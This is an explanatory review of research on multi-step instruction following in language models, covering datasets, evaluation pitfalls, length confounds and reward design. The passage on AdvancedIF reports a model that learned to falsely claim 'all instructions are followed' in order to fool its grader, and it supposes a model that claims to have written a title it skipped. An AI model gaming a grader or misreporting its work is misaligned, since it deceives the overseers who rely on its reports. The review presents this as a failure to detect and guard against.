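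4. Have a second person do the same for 100 of the examples, and settle any disagreements about what counts as a step.

If 10 of the 500 are multi-step, the estimated share is 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.6%. In a dataset the size of Alpaca, that interval corresponds to between about 570 and 1,900 multi-step examples.

A training example that pairs an instruction with two steps and a response that completes only one trains the model to skip steps. Generated datasets may well contain such examples, because many Self-Instruct instances contained errors.

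A language model can extend the count to a whole dataset. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the intentions in each query of several public training sets. They merged tags with the same meaning, leaving about 6,600, and measured complexity by the average number of tags per query. However, a query can have more tags than steps. One query in their paper asks for code and specifies the output format and error handling, so it has several intentions but only one step.

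In their quality check, GPT-4 judged that all the tags were right for 96.1% of the queries, but the check did not measure missing tags. To audit a model's step counts, a person should read some of the queries it counted as single-step and look for steps it missed. False alarms also matter when multi-step queries are rare. If they make up 1% of a set, and the model finds them all but also flags 2% of the single-step queries, about two-thirds of the queries it flags will be single-step.

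### Examples made with a fixed rule

Hu and colleagues began their retraining experiments by editing the Alpaca examples that have a separate input. They added "First repeat the input, then" before the instruction and a copy of the input before the response. They left the other examples unchanged. The table shows the all-steps rate on the repeat-and-answer test, in percent.

| Model | Tuned on Alpaca | Tuned on Alpaca with repetition |
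|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 | 84 |
| LLaMA-13B | 19 | 93 |
| LLaMA-7B | 18 | 85 |

The two LLaMA rows come from the preprint. The published paper gives the same results after retraining but labels the models Llama-2, so one version must have the names wrong.

These gains are too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 questions. But the training examples closely resembled the test, since thousands of them copied the input and then did something with it. More surprisingly, Llama-3-8B also got better at the step it had already practised. It answered 95 of the questions after retraining, up from 69, and the number of replies with neither step fell from 25 to 4.

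Hu and colleagues tried three new wordings of the instruction on 50 questions, including "Repeat and answer the input question". The retrained model did both steps in most replies with each wording, so it had not simply memorised one phrase. The LLaMA-7B tuned on ordinary Alpaca repeated the question without answering it for two of the wordings, and answered without repeating it for the third.

### Does the skill transfer to another step?

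In the transfer test, Hu and colleagues trained one version of Mistral-7B to repeat the input and another to paraphrase it, then tested each version on both kinds of query. The first column below is the accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, and the other two are all-steps rates. All figures are percentages of 100 questions.

| Training data | Question only, correct | Repeat and answer | Paraphrase and answer |
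|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 61 | 30 | 35 |
| Alpaca with repetition | 56 | 99 | 96 |
| Alpaca with paraphrase | 58 | 96 | 100 |

Training on one task worked almost as well as training on the other. However, the two tasks are very similar, because in both the model restates the question before answering it. The all-steps rate doesn't measure whether a step is correct, so a copied question could count as an attempted paraphrase. The evidence would be more convincing if a model trained only to repeat its input also stopped leaving out translations and titles.

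The new training may have caused the fall from 61% to 56% on plain questions, or the fall may be due to chance. If the scores are treated as two separate samples, the margin of error on their difference is about 14 points. Hu and colleagues fairly describe the accuracy as similar, but a test this small could miss a substantial loss.

The evidence on longer chains is weaker. The preprint reports that a LLaMA-7B trained only on repetition could handle more steps than it had seen in training. On queries that asked it to repeat, paraphrase and answer, that model scored 31.5 on ROUGE-L, compared with 38.2 for the model tuned on ordinary Alpaca and 40.9 for a version trained on both added tasks. ROUGE-L is a poor guide to whether a step is present, as the repeat-and-answer counts showed, so these scores neither support the claim that the training worked nor prove that it failed.

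### Letting a model write the examples

A fixed rule can only add steps that someone has thought of in advance. Seq-Instruct, the automatic method, has a language model decide what to add. Hu and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which worked through each training example as follows:

1. It read the instruction and chose one of four options: split the task in two, add a task before it, add a task after it, or leave it alone.
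2. Following a second prompt, it wrote the new instruction and kept details such as answer options.
3. It wrote a new response to the whole instruction.

They ran this twice, starting the second round from the first round's results. Each new example replaced the old one, so the dataset stayed at 52,000 examples.

Their prompts use the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom" as an example. If the model adds a task after it, the new instruction might also ask how the structure gives the atom its chemical properties. The new response must describe the nucleus and electrons, then explain how the outer electrons affect bonding. In the second round, the model would probably leave this instruction unchanged. The end marker now comes after the explanation of chemical properties instead of after the description. Tuning on this example trains a model to continue when the first task looks finished.

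For Alpaca, the model chose the four options in these proportions:

| | Split | Add before | Add after | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 7.4% | 51.2% | 24.5% | 16.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 63.0% |

Every change should add one task. If each original example had one task, the new set should average about 2.2 tasks per example, and at most 16.9% of the examples can have gone through both rounds unchanged. Because most of the examples changed, the experiment can't show how few multi-step examples would have been enough.

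Some of the additions were probably not real steps. When Hu and colleagues split the finished set into single tasks for another comparison, they got about 98,000, or 1.9 per example instead of 2.2. In the second round, the model changed 37% of the instructions, but their average length grew only from 44.7 to 45.2 tokens. "Read" is also among the most common main verbs in the new instructions, although the prompt ruled out reading as an added task. It is therefore worth running the audit on data generated this way too.

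### Results on open-ended queries

On SeqEval, the rewritten data raised the all-steps rate in all five comparisons below, but the rate fell slightly in another, which used FlanCoT examples matched for length. Hu and colleagues had the same model write new responses for the original, single-task versions, so the two columns don't differ in which model wrote the responses. FlanCoT here is a sample of 100,000 Flan examples with worked reasoning, and Tulu-V2 is a sample of the same size from a varied public mixture.

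| Base model | Training set | Writer of the responses | Original tasks | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 83.4% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | FlanCoT | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 79.8% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tulu-V2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | Command R+ | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 74.0% | 81.9% |

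The choice of model to write the responses mattered at least as much as the multi-step queries. With the original Alpaca tasks, switching from Command R+ to Llama-3-70B-Instruct adds almost 15 points, while adding steps to the Llama-written version adds 6. An evaluator who compared a new multi-step dataset with Alpaca's original 2023 responses could easily credit the steps with an improvement that came from better responses.

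The original Tulu-V2 tasks did as well as the multi-step Alpaca tasks, 89.6% against 89.3%. Tulu-V2 may already contain some multi-step queries, or its variety may help in another way. An audit of the dataset could determine whether it contains such queries.

The new data mostly helped on other tests too. With the Alpaca data, Llama-3-8B's score on school math problems rose from 17.7% to 34.5%, and its scores on general knowledge and coding rose by about 3 points. With FlanCoT, all three scores rose by 3 to 5 points. The clearest losses were in coding, where Mistral-7B solved 42.8% of problems within ten attempts after ordinary tuning but 32.6% after multi-step tuning. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 52.5% to 47.1% when Command R+ wrote the data.

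### Why the gains differ so much

The gains for Llama-3-8B with Alpaca data range from 6 to 70 points. Some of this variation reflects how many answers were incomplete to begin with, so the last column shows the share of incomplete answers that disappeared.

| Test | Added training data | Before | After | Incomplete answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and answer | Repetition, by rule | 27% | 95% | 93% |
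| XQuAD | Translation, by rule | 5.4% | 75.7% | 74% |
| XQuAD | Seq-Instruct | 5.4% | 53.3% | 51% |
| SeqEval | Seq-Instruct | 83.4% | 89.3% | 36% |

Training on wording close to the test prompt explains part of the pattern. For the XQuAD test, Hu and colleagues made a multilingual version of Alpaca in which a third of the inputs were in Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish. The instructions began "First, translate the input into English, then", nearly the same words as the test prompt. In those four languages, the model trained on this data did both steps for 87% of the questions, compared with 51% for the Seq-Instruct model. In the six languages missing from the translation data, the gap was much smaller, 68% compared with 55%.

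Even that comparison is slightly unfair to Seq-Instruct. Hu and colleagues describe a harder prompt for the automatic experiments, one that asked the model to translate, reason and then answer. The Seq-Instruct model also answered slightly more questions correctly, 46.1% against 44.7%, although it translated less often.

Seq-Instruct did better on XQuAD when it started from FlanCoT instead of Alpaca. It raised Llama-3-8B from 5.0% to 82.0%, more than the hand-made translation data had achieved. "Translate" is one of the most common main verbs in the rewritten FlanCoT instructions, while common verbs in the Alpaca ones include "use", "analyze" and "identify". Translation practice is therefore a likely reason for the difference, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

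A model may also need a certain level of skill before multi-step practice helps. Mistral-7B reached 57.7% on XQuAD with the hand-made translation data, but Seq-Instruct raised it only from 15.9% to 21.6%. However, the overlap check may have marked some poor translations as failures.

The SeqEval result doesn't fit the rehearsal explanation. Its queries come from the same rewriting method as the Seq-Instruct training data, only with GPT-4-Turbo as the writer, yet it shows the smallest gain. Most answers already passed before retraining, and a lenient grader would hide some of the remaining difference. Neither the 6-point gain on SeqEval nor the 68-point gain on the repeat-and-answer test is therefore a good estimate of the effect on an ordinary user's queries, which could lie anywhere between them.

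### Harder instructions without more steps

WizardLM also uses a language model to rewrite Alpaca's instructions, making them more complex and varied, but it does not specifically aim to add steps. Lu and colleagues found that WizardLM's queries have more tags on average than Alpaca's. If complexity of any kind taught a model to complete every step, training on WizardLM data should have helped on SeqEval.

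Instead, the Llama-3-8B tuned on it scored 73.9%, well below the 83.4% of ordinary Alpaca. Its score stayed between 71% and 76% whether the queries had two tasks or five. It solved 63.9% of the coding problems, compared with 53.7% for the Alpaca-tuned model and 56.5% for the multi-step one, so it wasn't worse in general. On the XQuAD prompts it did both steps 16.5% of the time, more than ordinary Alpaca's 5.4% but far less than Seq-Instruct's 53.3%.

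This is fairly good evidence that training on harder instructions can't replace training on multi-step ones. It doesn't explain why models trained on WizardLM data did worse on SeqEval than those trained on Alpaca data. One guess is that WizardLM's instructions call for long answers to a single demanding task, which would strengthen the habit of putting everything into one output. Reading the failed replies could show whether this is right.

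### Chains in which each output feeds the next

In most Seq-Instruct examples, the tasks are related but the second doesn't strictly need the result of the first. Hayati, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Instructions*, built a dataset in which the second task does need the first one's result. One example asks for a title for a text about ratatouille, then for a version of that title in the style of a blog.

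They started from 1,341 English tasks in an existing collection and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to shorten the instructions from an average of 62 words to 14. They then paired the tasks, using rules to exclude combinations that were unlikely to work. For example, a classification task could only come last, because a second task can do little with an output such as "positive". For each remaining pair, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to check whether the first output made sense as input for the second task and, if so, to write the second output. They joined pairs that shared a task to make three-step chains.

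Many invalid chains passed the automatic check. When the researchers read 100 chains of each length, 75% of the two-step chains and 59% of the three-step ones were valid. A three-step chain has two links, so if each link is valid 75% of the time, we would expect about 56% of these chains to be valid. At this rate, most chains of four or more steps would be invalid, which is a reason to have people check them.

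Hayati and colleagues added these chains to 13,410 single-task examples and tuned two models. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores for Alpaca-7B, which had already been tuned on single tasks.

| Further training | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Single tasks | 32.3 | 21.8 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| Single tasks and 2-step chains | 67.5 | 50.2 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
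| Single tasks, 2-step and 3-step chains | 67.1 | 67.5 | 53.3 | 44.9 |

Two-step chains made up only about 18% of the data in the third row, so multi-step examples can have a large effect even when they are a minority of the training set. The training also helped with chains longer than any in the training data.

These scores measure overlap with an expected answer, not whether the model completed every step. In one test query, the model must simplify a sentence and then judge the punctuation. The model tuned on single tasks changed the sentence slightly, did not judge the punctuation, and scored 75. A model trained only on three-step chains did both tasks but added an unrequested third, and scored 43.75.

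The expected answers also contain labels such as "Task 2 output", which a model learns from the chains and wouldn't otherwise produce. To see how much the content mattered, Hayati and colleagues trained another version on chains whose later outputs were random text from unrelated examples. It scored 50.1 on two-step queries, achieving about half of the improvement from 32.3 to 67.5. Much of the gain therefore came from learning what a two-part answer looks like. This could include learning to continue after the first part, which a step-skipping model needs to do, but ROUGE-L can't distinguish that from learning the labels.

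Counting the outputs comes closer to measuring a step rate. Before further training, Alpaca-7B gave a valid first output for 207 of the 588 two-step queries and a valid second output for 144. After training on chains, it gave both for all 588. The comparison favours the retrained model because it labelled its outputs, which made them easy to find. A language model had to pick out the original model's answer to each task, and could reject that answer as wrong.

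The same problem affects the paper's most striking result. When asked to summarise 300 Spanish articles and then translate each summary into English, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave an English summary every time but a Spanish one only once. After the model was trained on chains, the researchers counted 290 of each. But they identified the original model's summaries by language and the retrained model's by their labels. The retrained model's summaries labelled as Spanish had very little overlap with the Spanish references (4.9 on ROUGE-L), so some may not have been in Spanish. Checking 20 of them by hand would show whether the model had learned to write the Spanish summary or only to add the label.

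An experiment with images in the preprint by Hu and colleagues suggests that models use the earlier outputs in such chains to some extent. The researchers trained a model to describe an image before answering a question about it, then replaced its description with one of an unrelated image. Accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.1%. The false description evidently affected some answers, but the model still had the original image and usually answered correctly.

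### Joining examples and rewarding sequences

Joining existing examples produces multi-step data without needing a model to rewrite anything. *Mosaic-IT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined up to ten unrelated examples into one numbered query and joined their responses in the same order. Some queries also included instructions to answer in a different order or to ignore certain items. Packing the same examples into fewer, longer ones cut the training time for Mistral-7B by about three-quarters.

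A model grader preferred the resulting answers in 123 of 218 comparisons with ordinary tuning, and preferred the ordinary ones in 47. There was no improvement when each query combined at most two examples. This is compatible with the success of Hu and colleagues' data, which averages about two tasks per query, because the grader was judging answers to ordinary requests, not counting skipped steps. Putting ten examples into almost every query also removed the benefit, probably because the model saw too few short queries, so a training set should keep a range of lengths.

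Li, Chen and colleagues counted missed instructions in two commercial models. Given seven unrelated requests in a numbered list, GPT-3.5-turbo missed 6.4% and GPT-4-turbo missed none. When the prompt specified a shuffled order for the answers, they missed 31.2% and 0.5%. By 2024, a strong model could complete a plain list of seven requests, and the weaker one had far more trouble with the shuffled order than with the number of requests. Audits and training sets should include queries that require answers in a different order from the tasks.

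*LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer set, made by using GPT-4.1 to add one to five requirements to each instruction and arrange them in structures. These include 10,435 sequences and 10,574 conditions ("if this, do that"). Most of the requirements are constraints, but some are steps, such as translating a summary into Chinese.

They trained models on this set with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses and learns from their scores. In a sequence, each failure reduces the credit for everything after it. If a response fails the first of three items and gets the other two right, and each failure halves the later credit, its score is

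$$\frac{0 + 0.5 + 0.5}{3} \approx 0.33$$

A plain average would give 0.67. The discount makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones, but it could be counterproductive for independent steps, because failing the first reduces the credit for completing the rest.

The benefit was much larger for weak models than for strong ones. On ComplexBench, the 2024 test that includes sequences of tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved from 45.9 to 52.4, while Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, improved only from 78.5 to 79.2. Those scores cover both completing steps and following constraints, so they don't show whether the training reduced skipping. Measuring that would require running the models on multi-step queries and counting the missing outputs.

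## Separating multi-step data from length, variety and training method

Models trained on multi-step examples skip fewer steps, but those examples differ from ordinary ones in other ways besides the number of tasks, such as length. Two rounds of rewriting raised the average response in the Alpaca data from 296 tokens to 426. A model that had only learned to write longer responses would also cover more of any query. Hu and colleagues ran four further comparisons with Llama-3-8B that help to separate the effect of length from that of multi-step training.

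### Matching the length

One comparison sampled multi-step examples until their responses contained as many tokens in total as the responses in the ordinary set. For Alpaca, this took 36,000 of the 52,000 examples. Another paired ordinary and multi-step examples of equal length, which left 40,000 of each. The table shows the all-steps rates on SeqEval, in percent.

| Training sets | Alpaca, ordinary | Alpaca, multi-step | FlanCoT, ordinary | FlanCoT, multi-step |
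|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 83.4 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| Equal total tokens | 83.4 | 87.7 | 79.8 | 88.1 |
| Equal length, example by example | 79.6 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 86.2 |

When the total amount of training text was equal, the multi-step data kept most of its lead on Alpaca and almost all of it on FlanCoT, so the extra text explains little of the gain. But the totals were matched by using fewer multi-step examples without shortening them. Their responses were still over 40% longer on average than those in the ordinary data, so the model could have learned to write longer answers.

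Matching each example's length deals with that problem, and the case for multi-step data then looks much weaker. Its lead on Alpaca shrinks to 2.6 points, and on FlanCoT the ordinary data lead by 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues write in the main text that the multi-step models have "a clear edge" on sequential tasks, but for this comparison the main text covers only Alpaca, and the FlanCoT result is in the appendix.

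Either difference could be due to chance. If SeqEval has one query for each of AlpacaEval's 805 requests, the margin of error on such a difference is between 3 and 4 points when we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples. Two training runs on the same data can also produce slightly different models, and the paper gives only one figure for each training set.

The change in the ordinary FlanCoT model is harder to dismiss. Its rate rose from 79.8% to 87.7% with no added steps, after training only on examples that had a multi-step partner of the same length. The pairing probably removed many of the shortest ordinary examples. For FlanCoT, then, choosing different single-task examples raised the rate nearly as much as rewriting them all.

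The Alpaca results were the opposite. The ordinary model got worse after the matching, and the multi-step model fell from 89.3% to 82.2%, slightly below ordinary Alpaca at full size. The smaller number of examples can't be the reason, since 36,000 multi-step examples were enough for 87.7%. The matching probably removed the longest multi-step examples, which may have been especially useful because they were long or because they contained the most tasks.

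On the XQuAD prompts, the multi-step Alpaca model kept a large lead after matching, with 40.0% of its final answers correct against 27.4% for the ordinary model. The lead was smaller with the full sets, 46.1% against 38.5%, because matching lowered the ordinary model's accuracy more. This is good evidence that multi-step data have some benefit beyond length, though accuracy doesn't show how many steps the model completed.

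Length explains more of the improvement in school mathematics, where the multi-step Alpaca data raised the score from 17.7% to 34.5%. Ordinary data matched for length produced over four-fifths of that gain, with a score of 31.4%, compared with 28.1% for the matched multi-step data. An evaluator who saw only the results for the full-sized sets could easily conclude that training on several tasks had taught the model to reason in several steps.

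Matching response length also creates a problem. Two tasks usually take more words than one, so each task gets less space when the length is fixed. The comparison therefore tests whether a fixed number of words is better used on one task or on several. A developer is more likely to want to know whether several tasks help more than a longer response to one task. To test that, Llama-3-70B-Instruct could write single-task responses averaging 426 tokens for all 52,000 instructions. The training sets would then differ in the number of tasks, and nobody would have to remove examples that didn't fit.

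### The same content in separate pieces

Hu and colleagues also rearranged the multi-step Alpaca data without changing its content. In one version they split the examples into about 98,000 single-task examples, and in another they laid out each example as a conversation, with a response after every instruction. The quality score is the SeqEval grader's rating out of 5, and the AlpacaEval column shows how often a model grader preferred the tested model's answers to ordinary requests, adjusted for length.

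| Training data | All-steps rate | Quality | School mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca | 83.4% | 4.45 | 17.7% | 7.9% |
| Multi-step, split up | 23.1% | 1.96 | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Multi-step, as dialogue | 57.1% | 3.43 | 33.5% | 9.5% |
| Multi-step, in one message | 89.3% | 4.66 | 34.5% | 15.0% |

The split and joined sets contain the same tasks, but the models trained on them differ by 66 points in all-steps rate. The subjects covered and the total amount of practice therefore can't explain why the joined data worked. The split model wasn't generally worse than the ordinary one. It did better at mathematics and slightly better on AlpacaEval, but far worse on SeqEval, which GPT-4-Turbo created by adding tasks to AlpacaEval requests.

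This is what the data hypothesis predicts, because in the split data an end marker follows every task.

But ordinary Alpaca also consists mostly of single-task examples, and the model trained on it had a rate of 83.4%. If such examples were enough to cause the failure, that model should have done about as badly as the one trained on the split data, so splitting must have changed something else.

Shorter responses are unlikely to explain all of the 60-point fall. Dividing the same text among 98,000 examples gives an average response of about 226 tokens, only about a quarter shorter than in ordinary Alpaca.

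Missing context could do more damage. Take the query "Describe the basic components of an atom, then explain how the components are organised and how they interact." If the second instruction is separated from the first, it's unclear what the components belong to. If the split data contain many instructions like this, the model learns to answer requests whose subject is missing. It might then treat the parts of a SeqEval query as unrelated, which would fit the model's very low quality score.

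The split examples may also be narrower than ordinary single-task ones. A normal response to "Describe the structure of an atom" covers the components, how they are organised and how they interact. After splitting, one training response ends after listing the components. The model would then learn to stop where an ordinary Alpaca response continues. If this is the reason, the data hypothesis should be reworded to focus on how much of a request the response covers before it ends, since the number of tasks per example is only a rough measure of that.

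The dialogue version helps show the effect of missing context, because it keeps the earlier messages that later instructions refer to. Its all-steps rate is 34 points above that of the split data, so missing context may well be a large part of the problem. The joined data are another 32 points higher. They have the same tasks in the same order as the dialogue version, with the same earlier text available, and differ mainly in whether the requests arrive together. Of the four comparisons, this one therefore best tests the data hypothesis, and the 32-point gap supports it.

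Still, the dialogue model scored 26 points lower than the one tuned on ordinary Alpaca. Dialogues seem to be a poor substitute for single messages with several requests, and these may even have trained the model to wait for a second message when there was only one. Conversations with real users could have a different effect, since their messages sometimes contain several requests. A developer who adds conversations to a training set should therefore test multi-step queries separately.

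Reading 50 of the split model's failed answers would probably show what went wrong. If the model completes the first task well and then ends its answer, that would suggest early stopping, whereas if it asks for missing material or invents a new subject, that would suggest damaged instructions. The experiment would be fairer if each split instruction were rewritten to make sense alone, for example by changing "the components" to "the components of an atom".

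### Why ordinary Tulu-V2 does so well

Training on ordinary Tulu-V2 data gave about the same SeqEval score as training on multi-step Alpaca (89.6% against 89.3%), so a model can reach this level without deliberately written multi-step examples. The gain from adding steps to Tulu-V2 was only about as large as its margin of error.

Longer responses don't explain Tulu-V2's result, because its responses average 247 tokens, fewer than ordinary Alpaca's 296. The Tulu-V2 sample has 100,000 examples, almost twice as many as Alpaca, but the FlanCoT sample is the same size and its responses are almost the same length on average (243 tokens). Ordinary FlanCoT reached only 79.8%, so the 10-point difference between Tulu-V2 and FlanCoT must come from what the examples contain.

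Variety is a plausible explanation, because Tulu-V2 is a broader mixture than FlanCoT. A model trained on few forms of request can predict the right kind of answer from the first few words. A model trained on many forms has to use more of the request, which could also help it detect a second task.

Tulu-V2 may also have contained more multi-step queries to begin with. In the first round of rewriting, Llama-3-70B-Instruct split 30% of the Tulu-V2 instructions but only 7% of the Alpaca ones. The split rate is an imperfect measure, because the model can also split a single task, as it did with the atom. It also split 23% of the FlanCoT instructions, so the split rate doesn't explain why FlanCoT did so much worse.

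Adding another kind of task to a mixture doesn't always help. When Hu and colleagues combined Tulu-V2 with 20,000 examples from MetaMath, a mathematics set whose responses average 128 tokens, the share of SeqEval answers preferred to GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 50.6% to 36.0%. Because this measures preference, the model may have written worse answers without skipping more steps. But if variety does help, its effect must depend on which examples supply it and how many there are.

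Tulu-V2's advantage did not carry over to XQuAD, where its accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary Alpaca. A model trained on a data mixture can handle open-ended queries well and still be weak at a particular sequence of steps, such as translating and then answering.

An evaluator could separate the effect of variety from that of hidden multi-step examples by auditing the Tulu-V2 sample for multi-step queries and retraining without them. For comparison, a second model should train on the same sample with an equal number of randomly chosen single-task examples removed instead. If both models stay near 90%, variety is probably enough. If only the model trained without multi-step queries gets worse, those queries accounted for much of the original performance.

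### Scoring whole responses

So far, every model has learned from fixed responses, one token at a time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, instead scores whole responses that the model has written itself. The scores come from a reward model, which has learned from people's choices to predict which responses they would prefer. For a query $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

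$$R(x,y) = RM(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $RM$ is the reward model's score. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes moving away from the supervised model that training started from. RLHF could reduce skipping even if every training query has only one task, provided the reward model gives low scores to responses that end too soon.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this kind of training on multi-step queries. They used the AlpacaFarm models, built on the 2023 model LLaMA 7B, and compared three methods:

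- supervised tuning on answers from text-davinci-003
- best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one
- RLHF, starting from the supervised model.

Text-davinci-003 generated the multi-step queries, with instructions to make each step relate to the ones before it. One query was to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today. GPT-4 then chose between the tested model's response and a reference answer from text-davinci-003.

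RLHF won most often, followed by best-of-16 and then supervised tuning. Kirk and colleagues plot these win rates as bars but don't give the values. Results from Dubois and colleagues, who built the models, give a rough sense of scale. On ordinary requests, people preferred the RLHF model to text-davinci-003 in 55% of comparisons, and preferred the supervised model to it in 44%. Increasing the supervised training examples from 10,000 to 52,000 brought little or no benefit.

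The RLHF model also came first on ordinary requests, so its win on multi-step queries could just mean that it gives better answers in general. How much each model's win rate dropped from requests like those in its training data is more relevant. The drop was about the same for all three methods on AlpacaEval, but on the multi-step queries it was much smaller for RLHF than for supervised tuning. Multi-step queries therefore seem to widen the gap between the two, even though neither model was trained on data designed to include them.

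GPT-4 judged which response was better, not whether it was complete, so these results don't show that RLHF models skipped fewer steps. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs, and a longer answer can win by giving more detail on the same steps. The prompt for generating the test also included an instruction to keep outputs under 100 words, so the reference answers may have been short and easy for a longer response to beat. Some queries are also barely multi-step. For example, one is a request for a list of items in a first aid kit with the reason each is important, which a model could easily treat as a single output.

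An evaluator could run the same three methods on the released queries, mark each requested step as done or missed, and compare how often each method completes every step in answers of similar length. If RLHF still led, a preference for longer or better-written text would not fully explain its advantage.

Best-of-16 sampling is useful for another reason: it doesn't change the supervised model at all. Suppose a model completes all the steps in 27% of its responses, and each response to a given query has that same chance. The probability that at least one of 16 is complete is

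$$1 - (1 - 0.27)^{16} \approx 0.99$$

If almost every query gets at least one complete response in 16 attempts, the model can do all the steps in one response but doesn't do so reliably, and a method that selects or rewards complete responses will have some to use. If the same queries fail all 16 times, the model may need new examples. The evaluator should mark all 16 responses, not just the one the reward model picks, because that one may be incomplete.

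### Credit only for complete answers

A reward model trained on preferences may give a high score to a well-written answer with no title. A stricter reward checks every requirement. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick this way. A model turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no criteria, and another model marked the response against them. If $v_i$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward for $d$ criteria is

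$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{d} v_i$$

A response earns a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. If the criteria are the requested steps, the average of this strict reward is the all-correct rate. A fractional reward, the share of criteria met, would correspond to the correct-step rate. In the example of the two invented models that answered a shop's customer reviews, training with the strict reward would favour the answering pattern of Model A, which had the higher all-correct rate. Training with the fractional reward would favour that of Model B, which had the higher correct-step rate.

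He and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,645 prompts written by people, averaging 6 to 10 criteria each, depending on the category. The share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, averaged over three categories: long single requests, instructions carried over from earlier messages, and system prompts. On MultiChallenge, a conversation test from other researchers, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. Most requirements concern tone, format, length and similar constraints, so the results don't show how much the training would reduce skipped steps.

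The 6.7-point gain can't be credited to the reward alone, because the original Maverick had not trained on the new prompts. Comparing reward designs is more informative, since the prompts stay the same. The strict reward did best, averaging 58.1% against 53.6% for the fractional one. He and colleagues report 55.7% for an equal mix of the two, but the three category scores they give for it average 52.8%.

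The model trained with fractional rewards scored 49.8% on long single-message requests, well below the untrained model's 60.7%, and 64.4% on instructions carried over from earlier messages. Every other model in the paper scored higher on the single-message requests than on the carried-over instructions, so these two numbers may have been swapped. A swap wouldn't affect the average, but the possibility makes it risky to conclude that fractional rewards harm performance on single-message requests.

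The strict reward also had an advantage in the test because the benchmark, like the reward, counts a response only if it meets every criterion. He et al. acknowledge this. A model trained on fractional rewards might have met more criteria overall, but the all-or-nothing score wouldn't show it. He et al. also suggest that errors by the grading model make the fractional reward noisier, but this is less convincing. If a grader judged each of eight criteria correctly 95% of the time, independently, a perfect response would get the strict reward only 66% of the time, while its fractional reward would average 0.95.

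The strict reward may be a poor choice for a weak model. If the model completes a long query in 2% of its attempts and writes eight responses, the chance that at least one is complete is about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, every response gets zero, so omitting one step scores no better than omitting four. Training could start with two-step queries and move to longer ones once the model sometimes completes them, or use partial credit early on. LSRIF, the 2026 training method described earlier, gives partial credit but reduces it after a failed item.

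Any such reward also depends on a complete list of criteria and an accurate check of each one. In He and colleagues' first experiments, Maverick learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into giving high rewards. To address this, they trained the grader on human judgements and added two criteria, one against excessive self-evaluation and one against responses that end mid-sentence. For multi-step queries, a grader that accepts "I have also suggested a title" in place of a title would train the model to skip the title and claim to have written it. The deletion test for graders, including copies with a false claim of completion, is therefore worth running before training as well as before evaluation.

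### Testing data and method together

Few studies change the training method while keeping the data fixed. *RLSR* (2025) compares supervised tuning with reinforcement learning on the same Tulu and Infinity instruction data, using Llama and Qwen models. In one comparison, adding reinforcement learning after supervised tuning raised a truthfulness score from 49.2 to 51.1 and a coding score from 44.5 to 47.6, but lowered a commonsense score from 76.6 to 71.8. None of these tests measures how many steps a model completes, but the mixed results are a reason to measure other abilities too when changing the training method.

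Other researchers have changed the data instead. Kutomanov describes RECAST, a training set whose examples each contain many more constraints than the usual maximum of ten. Models tuned on it followed complex instructions better. A developer who combined such data with an all-or-nothing reward might get a better model, but couldn't tell which had helped.

Four models trained from the same base could separate the effects:

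| | Single-task queries | Multi-step queries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | Model 3 | Model 4 |

Both methods should use the same queries within each column, and the reward should be 1 only when a response completes everything requested in the query. If Model 2 skips far fewer steps than Model 1, the data matter even without reinforcement learning. If Model 3 does about as well as Model 2, scoring whole responses can make up for the lack of multi-step examples. Model 4 shows whether combining multi-step examples with whole-response scoring works better than either alone.

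Reinforcement learning adds training, so Models 1 and 2 should get a similar number of extra updates on supervised examples. The single-task and multi-step responses should have the same average length. Each model needs at least three training runs with different random seeds. The evaluator should count both words and steps in the test answers. If Model 4 completes more steps than Model 1 in answers of about the same length, longer answers can't be the reason.
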